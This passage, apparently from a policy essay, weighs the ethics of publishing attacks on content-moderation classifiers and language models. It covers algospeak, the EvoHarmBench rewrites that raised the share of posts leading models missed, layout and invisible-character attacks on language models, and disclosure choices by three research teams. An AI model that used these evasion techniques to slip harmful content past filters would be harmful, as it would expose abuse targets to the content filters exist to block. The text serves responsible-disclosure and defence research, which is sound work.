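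Algospeak can also shift harm onto readers, such as those who block posts about rape but see them anyway because the writer used "grape". Kulynych and colleagues warn that in an arms race, the people with the most knowledge and resources will probably have the best tools. A gambling company can pay for thousands of automatic rewrites, while a sex educator may have only a few spellings copied from other creators.

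### Do attack papers help abusers?

People who evade filters already know many ways to do it. All 5,002 posts in EvoHarmBench had got past moderation before the researchers collected them, and criminals were hiding invisible characters in links before researchers tried such characters on language models. Yang and colleagues defend publishing their layout attack on the grounds that anyone can bold or highlight text in an ordinary text editor. But they also call their contribution a systematic demonstration of how these features work in combination, which an ordinary user would not have had.

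According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps people who can apply an idea but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Suppose 1,000 people want to sell ham on forums that ban it. Twenty could invent an automatic attack, another 80 could build one from a description, and 900 could do neither. A paper would help the 80, but a free program that needs no technical skill could also help most of the 900, so releasing the program may do more damage than explaining the idea.

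Automation also lets people reuse what works. In 139 of EvoHarmBench's 229 groups of similar posts, rewrites made with the group's shared instructions succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. A spammer with instructions like these could disguise many advertisements without working out each one separately.

The harder a trick is to block, the longer it keeps working after publication. Perspective caught most of the misspelled insults from 2017 within a year, but its trouble with negated sentences lasted much longer. A platform can remove invisible characters with a simple clean-up program. Yang and colleagues expect that stopping their layout attack will require changes inside the models, because adding examples or rewriting the prompt doesn't work well enough on new layouts. Publishing a trick is easier to justify when platforms can easily block it than when they can't yet stop it.

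None of this shows how many abusers learn from papers. To find out, a platform could choose a published trick that leaves a distinctive pattern and count how often that pattern appears before and after publication. It would also have to check whether people learned the trick from the paper or from each other.

### Do robustness papers help censors?

A method for decoding disguised words works on both insults and political criticism, as in the example of the forum owner who bans complaints about bribes. But a large censor probably learns little from a paper on it, because Chinese companies already have engineers, reviewers and huge collections of banned posts. Jian and colleagues work at one of these companies. EvoHarmBench has no category for political posts, but people also use some of its disguises, such as homophones, to write about politics.

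A government with less expertise has more to gain, especially from free software that it can install without understanding how it works. It would still have to update the software as people invented new words, as platforms do.

Publishing a defence can also help people evade it, because they can practise on their own copy. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a test with Grover, an AI model that writes fake news and can also help detect it. When its creators removed the articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. A dissident could use the same method against a censor's published classifier.

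Publishing a protective tool carries the opposite risk, since censors can read papers too. A tool that works only while it is secret may fail soon after publication, and its users may not notice in time. The random homophones for Sina Weibo avoided part of this problem because the method didn't need to stay secret.

Albert and colleagues propose restrictions on companies that sell machine learning systems, modelled on efforts to control commercial spyware. Sellers would check customers' human rights records, refuse to sell to some governments, and not help customers strengthen a system against protesters. Albert and colleagues concede that voluntary rules have done little to stop abuses of spyware. They also suggest that systems keep a record of attempted attacks. In a censorship system, this record could serve as a list of dissidents, so it would have to be kept out of the authorities' reach.

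### What three recent teams did

The table compares how the researchers behind three recent attacks handled publication.

| | Shared | Held back | Notice to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Survey materials, test data and a basic version of the attack | Ready-made attacks on particular products, and code that searches for the best layout | None before submission; promised to six companies after acceptance |
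| Jian and colleagues | Testing program, for researchers who agree to use it only for defence | Original posts and platform data | None mentioned |
| Rusert | Code and examples, open to anyone | Nothing mentioned | None mentioned |

Yang and colleagues explain their decision in the most detail. They did not warn the companies first because the weakness affects language models in general and no company could fix it alone. They also thought the companies would need the full published method to build a defence. These are good reasons to publish eventually but weak reasons not to send the companies an early copy, since each could have started work on its own product. The team also admits that a skilled attacker could rebuild the method from the paper, so holding back code makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

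Jian and colleagues contradict themselves about what they will release. They promise the full data in the abstract, but in the ethics section they say both that they will withhold the raw posts and that the released benchmark contains anonymised posts. Withholding the posts protects the people who wrote them, but other users already know many of the disguises in them. The rewriting program could be more useful to an abuser because it roughly doubled the share of posts that leading models missed, so the restrictions on access to it matter more.

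Rusert, whose attack sets off false alarms in programs that detect altered text, gives two reasons for publishing: other researchers can build on the work, and the paper includes a simple defence that needs no retraining. The attack targeted detectors from earlier research papers rather than a company's product, so there was no obvious company to warn.

### Ways to reduce the harm

Before publishing, researchers could give companies a fixed period to respond. In software security this period is often about a month, but retraining and testing a classifier may take longer, and a company might do nothing. People who have already downloaded an open model may never install a corrected version. Researchers would also have to decide whom to warn, because reporting a weakness protects users when the company is filtering spam but may expose them when it is enforcing political censorship.

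Researchers could instead release their work in stages. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students then built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. A delay is more useful when the method is hard to copy and defenders have a fix to prepare. Limiting access to approved researchers would favour state laboratories, which can easily produce credentials, over anonymous dissidents, who can't.

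A paper could also state the political setting it assumes. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to be explicit about their motivations. For a text classifier, a paper would need to say who runs it, what it removes, who wants to evade it and what happens to those who fail. Rusert mentions censorship as a concern behind attack research, but the paper's two motivating examples are hate speech and spam. If a censor ran the classifier, the same false alarms could waste the time of people looking for dissent. Stating the setting wouldn't prevent misuse, and authors could treat it as a formality, as many did with the NeurIPS statements. But presenting every evasion as an attack on the public would be harder.

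Involving the people affected could reveal harms that researchers miss. Yang and colleagues say that publication could harm the targets of online abuse, among others, but they don't report asking any of these people whether or how to publish. Those consulted may disagree, since people who receive threats may want a stricter filter than people who keep losing harmless posts. Dissidents could also put themselves in danger by taking part.

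Independent audits would let outsiders test a platform's filter without publishing working attacks. An auditor could report how many disguised threats the filter misses and how many harmless posts it blocks, and give the examples only to the platform. Albert and colleagues also suggest using attack techniques to test models for bias. But limits on queries stop auditors as well as attackers, so an auditor needs special access. A platform that chooses its own auditor may also choose a lenient one. Under state censorship, the censor could use a private list of missed posts to fix the filter, so an auditor there should publish the wrongful removals and keep the successful evasions secret.
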